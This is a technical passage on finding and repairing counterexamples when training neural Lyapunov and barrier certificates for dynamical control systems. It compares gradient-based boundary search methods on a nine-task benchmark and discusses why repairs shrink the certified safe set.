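- The failing set must not be too small for the number of dimensions. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) makes the same proviso in its version of the theorem.
- The states must spread out over many dimensions to a similar extent. For a dataset of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set that contains 1% of the images but has an average distance of 6.59 from them. A network they trained had an error rate of 0.7%, and its errors were only 1.3 away. Digit images vary mostly along a few directions, so the geometry doesn't force errors to be close, and something else must explain why they are.
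- The search needs a usable gradient. In 500 dimensions, a step of the right length in a random direction will almost always miss.

Certificates for systems with two to twelve state variables don't meet the second condition. A gradient search may still work well on them, but that would be because the gradient points towards the violation, with little contribution from concentration of measure. The theorem would matter more for a certificate that takes camera images or hundreds of sensor readings as input.

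### Evidence from nine control tasks

The most relevant measurements come from Yang and colleagues' benchmark, Cersyve-9, which has nine simulated control tasks with two to six state variables. For each task, they trained a value network with two hidden layers of 32 units each until a verifier proved it valid. The table shows how many fine-tuning iterations and verifier calls this took.

| Task | State variables | Dynamics | Constraint | Iterations | Verifications |
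|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | linear | linear | 1,200 | 1 |
| Pendulum | 2 | nonlinear | linear | 1,100 | 1 |
| Unicycle | 3 | nonlinear | nonlinear | 6,900 | 1 |
| Lane keeping | 4 | linear | linear | 5,900 | 4 |
| Quadrotor | 4 | nonlinear | linear | 1,600 | 1 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | nonlinear | linear | 2,400 | 1 |
| Point mass | 4 | nonlinear | nonlinear | 8,600 | 4 |
| Robot dog | 5 | nonlinear | nonlinear | 6,300 | 2 |
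| Robot arm | 6 | linear | nonlinear | 25,200 | 15 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that counterexamples are harder to find in higher dimensions, and the two ends of the table fit this. The double integrator, a point that moves along a line under a controlled force, needed 1,200 iterations and one verification, while the robot arm needed 21 times as many iterations and 15 verifications. Across all nine tasks, the rank correlation between the number of state variables and the number of iterations is about 0.7.

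Between three and five variables, there is no visible trend. The unicycle has three variables and took over four times as many iterations as the quadrotor, which has four. The four tasks with four variables took between 1,600 and 8,600 iterations. The correlation comes mostly from the two easy tasks with the fewest variables and the one hard task with the most.

Whether a task's constraint is linear predicts its iteration count better than the number of variables does. All four tasks with a nonlinear constraint took more iterations than any of the five with a linear one. The tasks with nonlinear constraints also have more variables on average, so nine tasks aren't enough to separate the two effects. Nonlinear dynamics can't explain the result for the robot arm, since its dynamics are linear.

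A system's dynamics can also affect how hard it is to verify. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports that a simple network was enough to verify a linear system with four state variables in every configuration tested, but not enough to verify a benchmark with non-polynomial dynamics within 10,000 training epochs.

The closest thing to a controlled comparison in Cersyve-9 is between the unicycle and the point mass. Both have to avoid a circular obstacle, and the tasks differ only in the model of motion, which gives the point mass a second velocity component. The point mass takes 8,600 iterations and four verifications, compared with 6,900 and one for the unicycle. Both increases are in the expected direction, but this is only one pair of tasks, and Yang and colleagues report one result per task without any spread over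 repeated runs.

The number of iterations is also an indirect measure of how hard counterexamples are to find. A task can take many iterations because its counterexamples are rare, because it has many separate failing regions, or because repairing one region creates another. A network of fixed size may also fit a function of six variables less accurately than a function of two, and so start with more failures.

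Failed verifications are more informative, because each one means that the search, which tries 1,000 states per iteration, missed at least one counterexample. Verification failed 14 times on the robot arm. After the first 10,000 iterations, the search found hardly any more counterexamples, and most of those used for training came from the verifier.

Another comparison changes only the search method. On the two tasks with two variables, all three methods needed between 1,100 and 1,600 iterations. On the unicycle they needed 6,900, 54,100 and more than 100,000, and on the robot arm only one of the three finished within 100,000. The search method therefore matters little on the smallest tasks but a lot on the others. This supports the view that counterexamples become harder to find, not just harder to remove, although the gap between the methods doesn't widen steadily with each added variable.

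None of these figures measures the failing share of the state space. To isolate the effect of dimension, an experiment would have to add variables while keeping the type of dynamics, the constraint and the network's accuracy as similar as possible, for example by linking more and more identical pendulums. It would then estimate the failing share by random sampling before any repair. Gilmer and colleagues varied the dimension in this way for their classifier, but their networks soon became too accurate for random samples to measure the error rate. Random sampling would have the same problem with a certificate. With six variables and a single failing ball of radius 0.1, estimating the failing share with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 1.2 billion samples.

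## Searching for counterexamples

Retraining a certificate requires only some of its counterexamples, not an estimate of how common they are. A search can therefore concentrate on states where a failure is likely, which usually takes far fewer evaluations than sampling the whole domain at random. An engineer would normally start with random states, then try simulated trajectories and states near the boundary of the claimed set, and turn to gradient search when these yield no more counterexamples.

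### Why search before verifying

Yang and colleagues search in batches first because each verifier call returns only one counterexample. That counterexample may also be a very mild violation, since they ask the solver only whether a violation exists and give it no objective to maximise.

On the cart-pole task, in which a moving cart balances a pole, the verifier took 171.5 seconds to complete its proof. The 2,400 rounds of search and retraining before it took 83.3 seconds, or about 35 milliseconds per round, and each round ran 1,000 searches. That one verifier call took as long as roughly 4,900 rounds, though a call that fails can be shorter because the solver stops at the first counterexample. Proofs can take much longer. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong et al., 2025) reports 76,443 seconds, about 21 hours, for a cart-pole certificate in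 continuous time.

Yang and colleagues therefore call the verifier only when the search has found nothing for a set number of rounds, and they resume searching if it returns a counterexample. On their robot arm, the final proof took 5.5 seconds, about as long as 160 rounds, so the 14 failed calls were tolerable, but they would not have been with a 21-hour proof.

### Uniform samples

The simplest search draws random states from the domain and checks the conditions at each one. It needs neither gradients nor assumptions about where the failures are, so it is a reasonable first test while counterexamples are still common.

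Besides missing small failing regions, random sampling wastes every draw that lands outside the claimed set, which is often small. In the 2025 study by Li and colleagues, the final set for the cart-pole filled less than 1% of the training domain. In *Safe Control Under Input Limits with Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Liu, Liu and Dolan, 2022), the safe sets for a system with ten state variables filled between 0.006% and 0.019% of the domain, so at best about one draw in 5,200 landed inside.

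We can avoid this waste by moving the samples into the set. Li and colleagues do this by using gradient descent to reduce the amount by which a state's value exceeds the set's threshold. This amount is zero inside the set, so a state that starts outside stops soon after it enters. The resulting samples cluster near the boundary and cover the interior poorly.

### Simulated trajectories

We can also start the system inside the claimed set, run it forward and look for a step at which V becomes positive. This finds a fault whenever a trajectory passes through it. In the earlier one-variable example, the system multiplies x by 0.9 except on [0.50, 0.51], where it jumps out of the set. A random state has a 0.5% chance of lying in that interval, while a trajectory from a random state has a 4.9% chance of reaching it.

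Each trajectory needs up to seven evaluations, so the gain in efficiency is smaller than it appears from these figures. Finding the fault takes about 140 evaluations on average with trajectories, compared with 200 with single states.

If we move the faulty interval to [0.95, 0.96], the gain disappears. The only ordinary step that ends at x starts from x/0.9, which lies outside the claimed set for any x above 0.9. A trajectory can therefore visit the new interval only by starting there. More generally, if a system contracts towards a rest point, few trajectories from inside the set pass through the states just inside its boundary, where most invariance counterexamples occur.

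A common version of this test checks only whether each trajectory ends at the rest point. This tests the controller more than the certificate, since a system can converge even if V rises for a while on the way. Li and colleagues trained controllers and Lyapunov functions for a cart-pole and a planar quadrotor without any counterexample stage. Every run passed the trajectory test, but a gradient search found violations of the Lyapunov condition in all of them.

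A similar conflict appeared on a quadrotor with twelve state variables, this time after a long counterexample stage. More than a million trajectories from the claimed set all converged, but a longer gradient search with more starting points still often found counterexamples.

### Samples near the boundary

If the time step is short, the system can leave the claimed set only from states near its boundary, so it makes sense to sample there. Liu and colleagues train a control barrier function in continuous time and sample the boundary itself, because their invariance condition has to hold only there. A counterexample is a boundary state where no input within the motors' limits can keep the function from rising.

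To draw a boundary point, the sampler takes a random state p inside the set and adds a small random displacement to get a second state q. If the line segment from p to q crosses the boundary, the crossing point becomes the sample. Otherwise, the sampler tries again. The samples are close to uniform over the boundary as long as the displacements are small compared with its radius of curvature.

According to Liu and colleagues, the number of evaluations this takes doesn't depend on the number of state variables. However, the procedure also needs random states from inside the claimed set, which are slow to find by trial and error if the set fills only 0.02% of the domain. When they increased the number of boundary points per round from 100 to 500, training time rose from 1.9 to 11 hours, which they attribute mainly to sampling the boundary.

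Sampling only the boundary reduces the dimension of the search by one. With six state variables, the boundary is a five-dimensional surface, and a small failing patch on it is about as hard to hit as a small ball in a five-dimensional box. Boundary samples also miss constraint counterexamples deep inside the set, and invariance counterexamples where the system jumps from the interior to outside the set in one step, such as the jump from 0.5 to 1.5.

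### Gradient search from many starting points

A gradient search starts at a random state and repeatedly moves it in the direction that makes the violation worse. For invariance counterexamples, Yang and colleagues write the search as an optimisation problem:

maximise V(f(x)) over states x in the domain, subject to V(x) ≤ 0

For constraint counterexamples, the search maximises h(x) under the same restriction. Any allowed state with a positive objective value is a counterexample, so the search doesn't have to find the maximum.

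Gradient search makes the target much larger, because the search only has to start somewhere that leads to the failing region, while a random sample has to land inside it. For example, if the failing region is a ball of radius 0.1 at the centre of the box [−1, 1]^6, a random sample hits it with a probability of 8 in 100 million. A search that takes ten steps of length 0.1 can travel a distance of 1. If every search that started within this distance of the centre went straight to the ball, about 8% of random starts would succeed.

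Real searches do worse than this because they can end at a local maximum where the condition still holds. In their tutorial on the α,β-CROWN verifier, Li and colleagues note that gradient descent is fast but typically finds only a local optimum. The usual remedy is to run many searches in parallel from different starting points. If each search has probability q of reaching a counterexample, n independent searches all miss with probability (1 − q)^n. With 1,000 searches, the probability that all miss is 0.004% for q = 1% but 37% for q = 0.1%.

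Experiments by Liu and colleagues on a quadcopter balancing a pendulum show how much random samples can understate the worst violation. After training, 99% of random boundary states met the condition, and the violations at the rest averaged 1.75. A gradient search on the same function, with more samples and computing time than they used in training, found a violation of 15.19.

Large batches also make retraining more stable. With a single counterexample per round, training didn't finish. With 10 it took 2.5 hours, and with 50 or 100 it took 1.9. Liu and colleagues give two reasons. Fixing one counterexample can create a failure at another, and training on many at once makes this less likely. A single search may also stop far from the worst violation, and the weight update then corrects the wrong part of the network. They start half of the searches in each batch at random boundary points and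 the other half where the previous round's searches ended. (Their main experiment used batches of 500, the slowest size that finished.)

A gradient search works only if the objective rises on the way to the failure. In the one-variable example with V(x) = |x| − 1, the gradient on either side of the faulty interval [0.50, 0.51] points towards x = 1, because larger values of x lead to larger successors. The search can therefore only land in the interval by chance. Abrupt changes in the dynamics, such as contact with a wall, can create similarly isolated faults in real systems, so keeping some random samples is worthwhile even after a gradient search has taken over.

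### Why the search stalls at the boundary

Ordinary projected gradient descent, or PGD, keeps each state inside a box by clipping its coordinates. The restriction V(x) ≤ 0 is harder to enforce, because the claimed set has an irregular shape and there is no formula for moving a state back into it. The obvious solution is to shorten any step that would leave the set. Yang and colleagues call this PGD with backtracking. Each step is

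x_new = P(x + α · η^s · g)

where g is the gradient of the objective scaled to length 1, α is the step size, η is a factor between 0 and 1, and P moves the state back into the domain if necessary. The search tries s = 0, 1, 2 and so on until V(x_new) ≤ 0.

This works well in the interior but badly near the boundary, because there the objective's gradient often points almost straight out of the set. For invariance counterexamples, we can see why by writing one time step as f(x) = x + Δt · F(x), where F(x) is the system's velocity. To first order,

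V(f(x)) ≈ V(x) + Δt · ∇V(x) · F(x)

The objective is V plus a correction proportional to the time step Δt. For small Δt, the objective's gradient is nearly the same as V's, which is perpendicular to the boundary. The same problem arises for constraint counterexamples where the boundary of the claimed set is close to the constraint's boundary.

Suppose the boundary is the horizontal axis, the claimed set lies below it, and the search has reached a state 0.01 below the boundary. The gradient of V, scaled to length 1, is (0, 1), and the gradient of the objective is (0.6, 0.8). With α = 0.1, a full step would move the state up by 0.08 and out of the set. With η = 0.8, the search must shorten this step ten times to stay in the set, and the next step 19 times. If it allows at most 20 reductions per step, it stops after these two steps, having moved about 0.007 sideways.

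Allowing more reductions wouldn't help much because, as Yang and colleagues say, this method can search towards the boundary but not along it. Every step moves the state up by 0.8 for each 0.6 it moves sideways, so the total sideways movement can't exceed three-quarters of the initial distance to the boundary, or 0.0075 here. If the nearest counterexample is 0.1 further along the boundary, the search never reaches it.

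### Moving along the boundary

The search of Liu and colleagues, which the later comparison calls *projected boundary search*, avoids the problem by staying on the boundary. It starts from boundary points and, at each step, removes the part of the gradient that is perpendicular to the boundary. Where the boundary is parallel to the first axis, for example, (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0.6, 0). Because the boundary curves, a step can still move the state off it, so a second gradient descent brings the state back by reducing |V(x)| towards zero.

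Keeping every state of the search on the boundary is a natural choice for a continuous-time condition whose counterexamples all lie exactly there. In discrete time, a counterexample can lie slightly inside the boundary, and Yang and colleagues argue that only the final state of a search has to be close to it. Forcing every intermediate state onto the boundary prevents the search from taking shorter paths through the interior.

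Their own method, *boundary-guided backtracking*, starts with the ordinary gradient step. If the step would leave the set, the method shortens it and also turns it towards the boundary's tangent plane. Let g be the objective's gradient and c the gradient of V, both scaled to length 1. The turning vector b has to meet three requirements:

- It lies in the same plane as g and c, which gives the shortest turn from g towards the tangent plane.
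- It is perpendicular to g, so adding it doesn't reduce the objective, to first order.
- It points away from c, so it leads back into the set.

To construct b, we start with −c, which points straight back into the set, and subtract its component along g. This leaves (g · c)g − c, which we scale to length 1. Its dot product with g is zero, as required. Its dot product with c is (g · c)² − 1 before scaling, which is negative unless the two gradients are parallel.

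On attempt s, the method tries the step

α · η₁^s · (η₂^s · g + (1 − η₂^s) · b)

where η₁ controls how quickly the step shrinks and η₂ how quickly it turns. Yang and colleagues use η₁ = 0.8 and η₂ = 0.5. For s = 0, the step is the ordinary gradient step. As s grows, the direction approaches b.

In the example above, g = (0.6, 0.8), c = (0, 1) and g · c = 0.8. The unscaled turning vector is 0.8 · (0.6, 0.8) − (0, 1) = (0.48, −0.36), which has length 0.6, so b = (0.8, −0.6). The first attempts are then:

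| Attempt s | Direction | Step with α = 0.1 | Outcome from 0.01 below the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.060, 0.080) | leaves the set |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.1) | (0.056, 0.008) | stays inside |
| 2 | (0.75, −0.25) | (0.048, −0.016) | not needed yet |

The search accepts the second attempt and moves 0.056 sideways in one step. It is then only 0.002 below the boundary, so the next step needs s = 2, whose direction points back into the set. This leaves enough room to use s = 1 again on the third step. After three steps, the search has moved 0.16 along the boundary, more than 20 times as far as PGD with backtracking moved before it stopped.

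Each of these steps still increases the objective, to first order, because b is perpendicular to g. But the objective rises more slowly than it would along the plain gradient direction. For s = 2, the slope is only a quarter as large. Yang and colleagues have no theoretical result on how fast the method converges.

If g and c are parallel, the turning vector is zero and the method cannot turn. At a boundary state, this is the usual condition for a local maximum, since no small movement along the boundary improves the objective to first order. Boundary-guided backtracking is therefore a local search and, like any other, needs many starting points.

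The 2025 method of Li and colleagues instead builds the restriction into the objective. In discrete time, the equivalent is to maximise the smaller of −V(x) and V(f(x)), which is positive only at an invariance counterexample with V(x) < 0. The search can then step outside the set, where following the gradient of −V(x) brings it back in. In the two-dimensional example, one step outwards along (0.6, 0.8) and one step back along (0, −1) add up to (0.6, −0.2), so this search also moves along the boundary. It is simpler to program than either boundary method, but Yang and colleagues didn't include it in their comparison.

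### How the methods compare

Yang and colleagues trained certificates for the nine tasks in their benchmark with three different search methods. In each round of training, they ran 1,000 searches of ten steps with a step size of 0.1 and then updated the network on the counterexamples. They stopped any run that reached 100,000 rounds without a verified certificate. The table shows the number of rounds and the time in seconds, which includes failed verifications but not the final proof.

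| Task | State variables | Projected boundary search | PGD with backtracking | Boundary-guided backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 1,600 (25 s) | 1,200 (50 s) | 1,200 (29 s) |
| Pendulum | 2 | 1,500 (31 s) | 1,100 (55 s) | 1,100 (31 s) |
| Unicycle | 3 | over limit | 54,100 (3,964 s) | 6,900 (175 s) |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 41,000 (916 s) | 33,100 (2,370 s) | 5,900 (185 s) |
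| Quadrotor | 4 | 21,800 (578 s) | 3,100 (224 s) | 1,600 (55 s) |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 43,800 (1,277 s) | 62,600 (4,590 s) | 2,400 (83 s) |
| Point mass | 4 | over limit | 35,100 (3,199 s) | 8,600 (322 s) |
| Robot dog | 5 | over limit | 51,500 (3,436 s) | 6,300 (334 s) |
| Robot arm | 6 | over limit | over limit | 25,200 (854 s) |

On the two smallest tasks, projected boundary search took slightly less time than the other methods. On every larger task, boundary-guided backtracking needed the fewest rounds. Its advantage over PGD with backtracking ranged from a factor of about 2 on the quadrotor to 26 on the cart-pole, and it was the only method to finish on the robot arm. In a separate test, switching from PGD with backtracking to the new search didn't noticeably change the size of the verified sets.

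Yang and colleagues attribute the poor results of projected boundary search to its repeated projections. The extra computation can't be the reason, because this method took the least time per round on all five tasks it finished. On the cart-pole, a round took about 29 milliseconds, compared with 35 for boundary-guided backtracking and 73 for PGD with backtracking. The method must have found fewer counterexamples or ones less useful for training, possibly because the projection is only approximate. A state that ends up slightly outside the boundary has V(x) > 0 and doesn't count as a counterexample in discrete time.

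The inventors of the winning method reported these results and also chose its settings. The networks were small, and each method has only one result per task. The quadrotor result might well change with a different random seed, but it is hard to explain a factor of 26 or five runs over the limit by the choice of seed. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to projected boundary search, which Liu and colleagues designed for continuous time, where Yang and colleagues accept that projection may be necessary.

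Liu and colleagues got good results with this search on a harder problem, a quadcopter with ten state variables and four inputs. The search has to consider the best available input at each boundary state. Because the barrier function's rate of change depends linearly on the input, the best input is always at a corner of the allowed set, and with four rotors there are only 16 corners to check. The neural certificate kept the system inside the claimed set in over 99% of simulated runs, compared with about 80% for a barrier function whose formula the team chose by hand. Neither certificate is valid, since even the better one fails at about 1% of the sampled boundary states.

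### Starting from a better certificate

All of these searches work best on a certificate that is already nearly correct. Li and colleagues report that if the first network is poor, counterexamples accumulate faster than training can remove them. The first stage of their 2025 method therefore looks for a good controller and Lyapunov function, and only the second stage searches for counterexamples.

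The first stage uses a theorem by Zubov that describes the exact region of attraction. For a system with its rest point at the origin, one version of his function is

W(x) = tanh(a · ∫ ‖x(t)‖^p dt), with the integral running from t = 0 to infinity

where x(t) is the trajectory that starts at x, and a and p are positive constants. The integral adds up how far the system is from the rest point over its whole future. It is small for states that settle quickly. For states that never settle it is infinite, so W = 1. The region of attraction is exactly the set where W < 1.

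A network that approximates W gives an estimate of this region throughout training: the states where its output is below a threshold c close to 1. Li and colleagues use this estimate to choose training states, moving one batch into the region by gradient descent and another towards states where the output is close to 1. The region could collapse onto the rest point if they trained only on states outside it, and training only on states inside would give no information about how to enlarge it.

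They also expand the training domain, starting from a small box around the rest point. At regular intervals, they simulate trajectories from the estimated region and extend the box to the farthest states that the converging trajectories reach. A small fixed box would limit the region that the certificate can cover, and a large one would consist mostly of states outside the region.

Each training target combines the integral over a short simulated stretch of the trajectory, which can be as little as 0.01 seconds, with an estimate of the rest of the integral from the network's own output at the end of that stretch. This avoids having to simulate each trajectory until it settles.

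The second stage then searches for states where the certificate fails to decrease. It leaves out a small region around the rest point, because the network's minimum need not lie exactly there. To see which parts of the method matter, Li and colleagues removed them one at a time on the cart-pole and the planar quadrotor:

- With random training states instead of Zubov-guided ones, no run passed any test, including the trajectory test.
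- With only the counterexample stage, again no run passed any test.
- With only the first stage, every run passed the trajectory test but none passed the gradient search.
- With the full method, every run passed both. On the cart-pole, the verifier also proved every certificate, while on the quadrotor the team didn't obtain a full proof.

These results suggest that the choice of training states can determine whether a counterexample search is worth running. The verified region for the cart-pole had a volume of about 306, compared with 0.93 for the best earlier method in the comparison. This 330-fold difference is hard to interpret because the earlier methods use discrete-time versions of the systems. The removal experiments avoid this problem but cover only two systems.

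### Rare-event simulation

Structural reliability engineers face a similar problem when they estimate failure probabilities too small for plain random sampling. One of their standard methods, *multilevel splitting* (also known as subset simulation), reaches a rare failure through a series of more common events. We can apply the same idea to a certificate.

We need a score that measures how close a state is to violating the condition, such as min{−V(x), V(f(x))} from the previous section. We draw 1,000 random states, keep the 100 with the highest scores and use the lowest score among them as a threshold. From each of these 100 states we start a Markov chain, a random walk in which each move depends only on the current state. We reject any move to a state that scores below the threshold, and continue until we have 1,000 states again. Then we repeat the process with a higher threshold.

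Each level reduces the remaining share of the state space by a factor of ten. With twelve state variables, a random sample hits the failing ball with a probability of 3 in 10^16, so reaching it would take 16 levels. At 1,000 states per level, that is about 16,000 evaluations, or several times more if the walks need extra moves to spread out, compared with 3 × 10^15 for random sampling. This estimate assumes that the score rises steadily towards the ball from every direction.

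Unlike gradient search, splitting works with simulators that don't provide gradients, and it also estimates how much of the state space fails. But the score can still lead it away from counterexamples, as it can with gradient search. In the one-variable example, the highest scores outside the faulty interval are near x = 1 and x = −1, so splitting concentrates its samples there and is likely to lose any that start near the fault.

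### When the search finds nothing but verification fails

An ineffective search typically finds no counterexamples for many rounds, then the verifier returns one, and the same thing happens again after retraining. Yang and colleagues list this pattern among the four ways their training can fail, and conclude that counterexamples exist but the search isn't good enough to find them. Training for their robot arm followed this pattern for a while before the fifteenth verification succeeded. If the search keeps finding counterexamples that training can't remove, the retraining may be the cause instead. The search may also not be at fault if the verifier times out.

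To find out what is wrong, we can first evaluate V(x) and V(f(x)) at the state the verifier returned. If V(f(x)) is zero to within the solver's tolerance, the state may be one of the harmless boundary cases described earlier, in which case the search correctly omitted it.

If a known counterexample is a real violation, we can test the search by starting it close to that state and then farther and farther away. If the search finds the counterexample only from nearby, it needs more starting points or more steps. If it moves away even when it starts next to the counterexample, it needs a different objective or way of handling the boundary. We can also place extra starting points around known counterexamples or in regions where the verifier's result was inconclusive.

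## Removing counterexamples without creating new ones

Once a search has found a counterexample, training has to change the network's weights so that the condition holds there. Every weight affects V at many states, so the repair also changes V at states where the condition already held. This can turn valid states into new counterexamples and push safe states out of the claimed set.

### What one update changes

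Let φ(x) be the gradient of V(x) with respect to the weights. If a gradient step of size η raises V at a state x, then V at another state z changes by about η φ(z) · φ(x). For neighbouring states, the two gradients usually point in similar directions, so V rises at both.

An invariance counterexample involves two states, x and f(x), which are close together if the time step is short. Training reduces the difference V(f(x)) − V(x), but the gradients of the two terms largely cancel, so the difference shrinks slowly and both values may move in the same direction.

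Take the pendulum state x from the first section, with V(x) = −0.02 and V(f(x)) = 0.03, and let y be the state one step before x. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that training changes only two weights and that V is their weighted sum of two features. The features are (1.8, 0.7) at y, (2, 1) at x and (1, 1) at f(x). With starting weights of (−0.05, 0.08) and η = 0.015, the values are:

| Stage | V(y) | V(x) | V(f(x)) | Counterexample |
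|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −0.034 | −0.020 | 0.030 | x |
| After an update on x | −0.007 | 0.010 | 0.045 | y |
| Then an update on y alone | −0.016 | −0.0005 | 0.038 | x again |
| Or an update on x and y together | 0.011 | 0.030 | 0.053 | none |

The first update reduces the difference between V(f(x)) and V(x) from 0.05 to 0.035, as the loss is designed to do. But both values rise, and x stops being a counterexample only because it has left the claimed set. The state y is still in the set, but its next state is now outside, so y is a counterexample. An update on y alone pulls V(x) back below zero, which makes x a counterexample again. An update on both states removes both counterexamples but leaves x and y outside the set.

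If the pendulum breaks the constraint some time after x, this result is correct. If it doesn't, the certificate has lost two safe states, and any state in the set that steps to y is a new counterexample.

### Why the set shrinks

Yang and colleagues use one loss for each type of counterexample:

L_con = average of −V(x) over constraint counterexamples

L_inv = average of V(f(x)) − V(x) over invariance counterexamples

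Raising V at a constraint counterexample is always right, because h(x) > 0 there regardless of the network's weights. But raising V by the same amount at every state reduces L_con just as well, and it leaves L_inv unchanged because the constant cancels. Neither loss penalizes this uniform rise, even though it shrinks the zero-sublevel set. L_inv can also fall while both V values in it rise, as in the pendulum example, and Yang and colleagues suspect that this is why the set shrinks so much in practice.

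At the extreme, V is positive everywhere and the claimed set is empty. Both conditions then hold because they only apply to states with V(x) ≤ 0, so a verifier would pass a useless certificate.

As printed, the two losses also keep pushing after a repair. L_con goes on falling as V(x) rises far above zero. Chen, Molu and Fazlyab (2024), in *Verification-Aided Learning of Neural Network Barrier Functions with Termination Guarantees*, use losses that are zero wherever the condition already holds, so a repaired state has no more influence unless it fails again. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, use the same form but ask for a small margin as well. (String stability means that a disturbance doesn't grow as it passes along a chain, such as a line of cars.)

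### Which states to train on

The third row of the pendulum table is a small example of *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on new data undoes what a network learned from old data. Researchers usually guard against this by continuing to train on the old data too. Yang and colleagues store their counterexamples in a dataset and draw from it at random. Chen and colleagues add each round's counterexamples to the training set and keep the earlier ones.

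Training only on recent counterexamples takes less computation and concentrates on current faults, but old faults can return, and the search then has to find them again. This is worst for counterexamples that only the verifier found, because the search has already missed them and finding them again may take another slow verifier call. If storage or computing time is limited, these are the ones to keep.

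Keeping every counterexample has the opposite problem, because updates rarely sample the new ones. Suppose the store holds 100,000 states, the verifier adds one more, and each update draws 256 at random. The new state then appears about once every 390 updates. We could reserve part of each batch for the newest states, or periodically re-test the whole store, which takes little compute, and train on the states that currently fail. Yang and colleagues don't compare different mixtures of old and new states, so we have no measured ratio to recommend.

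It also matters how long training keeps raising V at a counterexample. A constraint counterexample must have V > 0 in every valid certificate, so raising V there can't wrongly exclude that state itself. An invariance counterexample x may instead need a lower V at the next state. If the loss keeps raising V(x) after the condition holds, it can exclude a safe state.

If only the counterexample itself is added to the training data, the network may learn a narrow bump around it and still fail nearby. After each failed verification, Zhou and colleagues therefore sample several points in a small neighbourhood of the counterexample and add them to the training data, so that the network learns smooth behaviour there. Chen and colleagues use such nearby samples as starting points for projected gradient descent and add the states where these searches end.

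Adding samples near a counterexample also helps when the store of training points is so large that a batch rarely includes the counterexample itself. With 100 neighbours added, a batch of 256 contains one of them about every fourth update. Determining the value and slope of V at a point takes at least one more sample than the number of state variables (13 samples for twelve variables), so this part of the work grows slowly with dimension. A reasonable first guess for the neighbourhood's radius is that of the ball, described earlier, in which the condition is guaranteed to fail.

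Chen and colleagues cite a finding by Ash and colleagues that a network that resumes from its previous weights whenever new data arrives often generalises worse than one trained from scratch. For a certificate, worse generalisation means more counterexamples between the training states. Chen and colleagues compromise between the two approaches with a method called *shrink and perturb*. After each failed round, they multiply every weight by a factor between 0 and 1 and add a scaled-down copy of the weights of a new random network. This weakens earlier repairs, so it only makes sense if the old counterexamples are still in the training data.

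### Getting safe states back

To counter the shrinkage, we can add a loss term that lowers V at some states. The older method, used by Chang et al. and Liu et al., lowers V at random states without distinguishing safe from unsafe ones, so it also adds states to the region from which the system later breaks the constraint. Removing these states means more counterexamples and more training.

Yang and colleagues lower V only at *entering states*. These are outside the claimed set, satisfy the constraint and step into the set. Adding such a state x to a valid set S is safe:

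1. Every state in S ∪ {x} satisfies the constraint, because S is valid and h(x) ≤ 0.
2. Every state in S ∪ {x} steps into S, because S is invariant and f(x) is in S.

During training, though, S isn't yet valid, so the proof doesn't apply. In the earlier one-variable system, the states between 0.556 and 0.567 step into the faulty interval [0.50, 0.51]. If training has excluded these states from S but not yet the faulty interval, they count as entering states, and the remedy adds them back to S even though they lead straight to a violation. A network also can't add a single state without affecting its neighbours. In practice the method therefore requires V(f(x)) ≤ −0.01 and h(x) ≤ −0.01, to keep a small distance from both boundaries.

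Yang and colleagues argue that mistakes are rare because the first training stage leaves the set close to the true one and fine-tuning soon makes it smaller than the true one. The second reason is probably stronger, since the first stage tends to produce a set that is too large. A mistake lengthens training but does not compromise safety, because the verifier still checks the final result.

The remedy works backwards through the dynamics. A state two steps away from the set becomes an entering state only after the state in between has joined the set. The remedy therefore can't reach a separate safe region from which the system never enters the present set. It also can't refill an empty set, because no state leads into one. Lowering V at random states can do both.

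The table shows each remedy's results on the nine benchmark tasks. The first three columns of figures give the share of safe states that the verified certificate classifies as safe, and the last three give the number of fine-tuning iterations. As with the robot dog, Yang and colleagues used 100-step simulations to judge which states are safe.

| Task | Share: no remedy | Share: random states | Share: entering states | Iterations: no remedy | Iterations: random states | Iterations: entering states |
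|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 0.897 | 0.960 | 0.940 | 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Pendulum | 0.856 | 0.952 | 0.962 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Unicycle | 0.671 | 0.907 | 0.911 | 1,200 | 3,900 | 6,900 |
| Lane keeping | 0.651 | 0.693 | 0.750 | 3,500 | 1,600 | 5,900 |
| Quadrotor | 0.872 | 0.901 | 0.906 | 2,200 | 2,300 | 1,600 |
| Cart-pole | 0.014 | 0.207 | 0.404 | 4,100 | 14,500 | 2,400 |
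| Point mass | 0.180 | 0.549 | 0.594 | 1,600 | 7,500 | 8,600 |
| Robot arm | 0.000 | 0.405 | 0.403 | 3,500 | 79,300 | 25,200 |
| Robot dog | 0.659 | 0.865 | 0.872 | 4,000 | 12,200 | 6,300 |

(The last pendulum figure is 1,100 in their other tables.)

Using either remedy is clearly better than using none, since both enlarged the set on every task. Without a remedy, the robot arm's set was empty and the cart-pole's contained 1.4% of the safe states. Yang and colleagues say that more of the safe states are lost without a remedy as state variables are added. This is roughly true, but the robot dog, with five variables, kept far more than the cart-pole, with four.

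Entering states had a large advantage over random ones only on cart-pole, where the share nearly doubled, from 0.207 to 0.404. On the other eight tasks, the two remedies were within 0.06 of each other, and random states did slightly better on the double integrator and the robot arm. Each figure comes from one run, so differences of 0.01 or less may mean nothing.

Entering states seem to save a lot of training on some of the harder tasks. Training with them took a third as many iterations as training with random states on the robot arm, and a sixth as many on the cart-pole. It took more iterations on the unicycle, lane keeping and the point mass, although Yang and colleagues write that random states never took fewer. Even the better remedy leaves about 60% of the safe states on the cart-pole and the robot arm outside the certified set, so a safety filter built on either certificate would often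 intervene when there was no danger.

### The robot arm from start to finish

The robot arm's training run had two phases. In about the first 10,000 iterations, the search found many counterexamples per iteration, and each update pushed many of them out of the set. The share of safe states that the certificate recognised fell quickly. The verifier never ran in this phase.

In the remaining 15,000 iterations, the few new counterexamples came mostly from the verifier. Repairing them took a lot of time but hardly changed the recognised share. Nearly all the shrinkage therefore happened in the bulk phase, which is when a remedy against it matters most.

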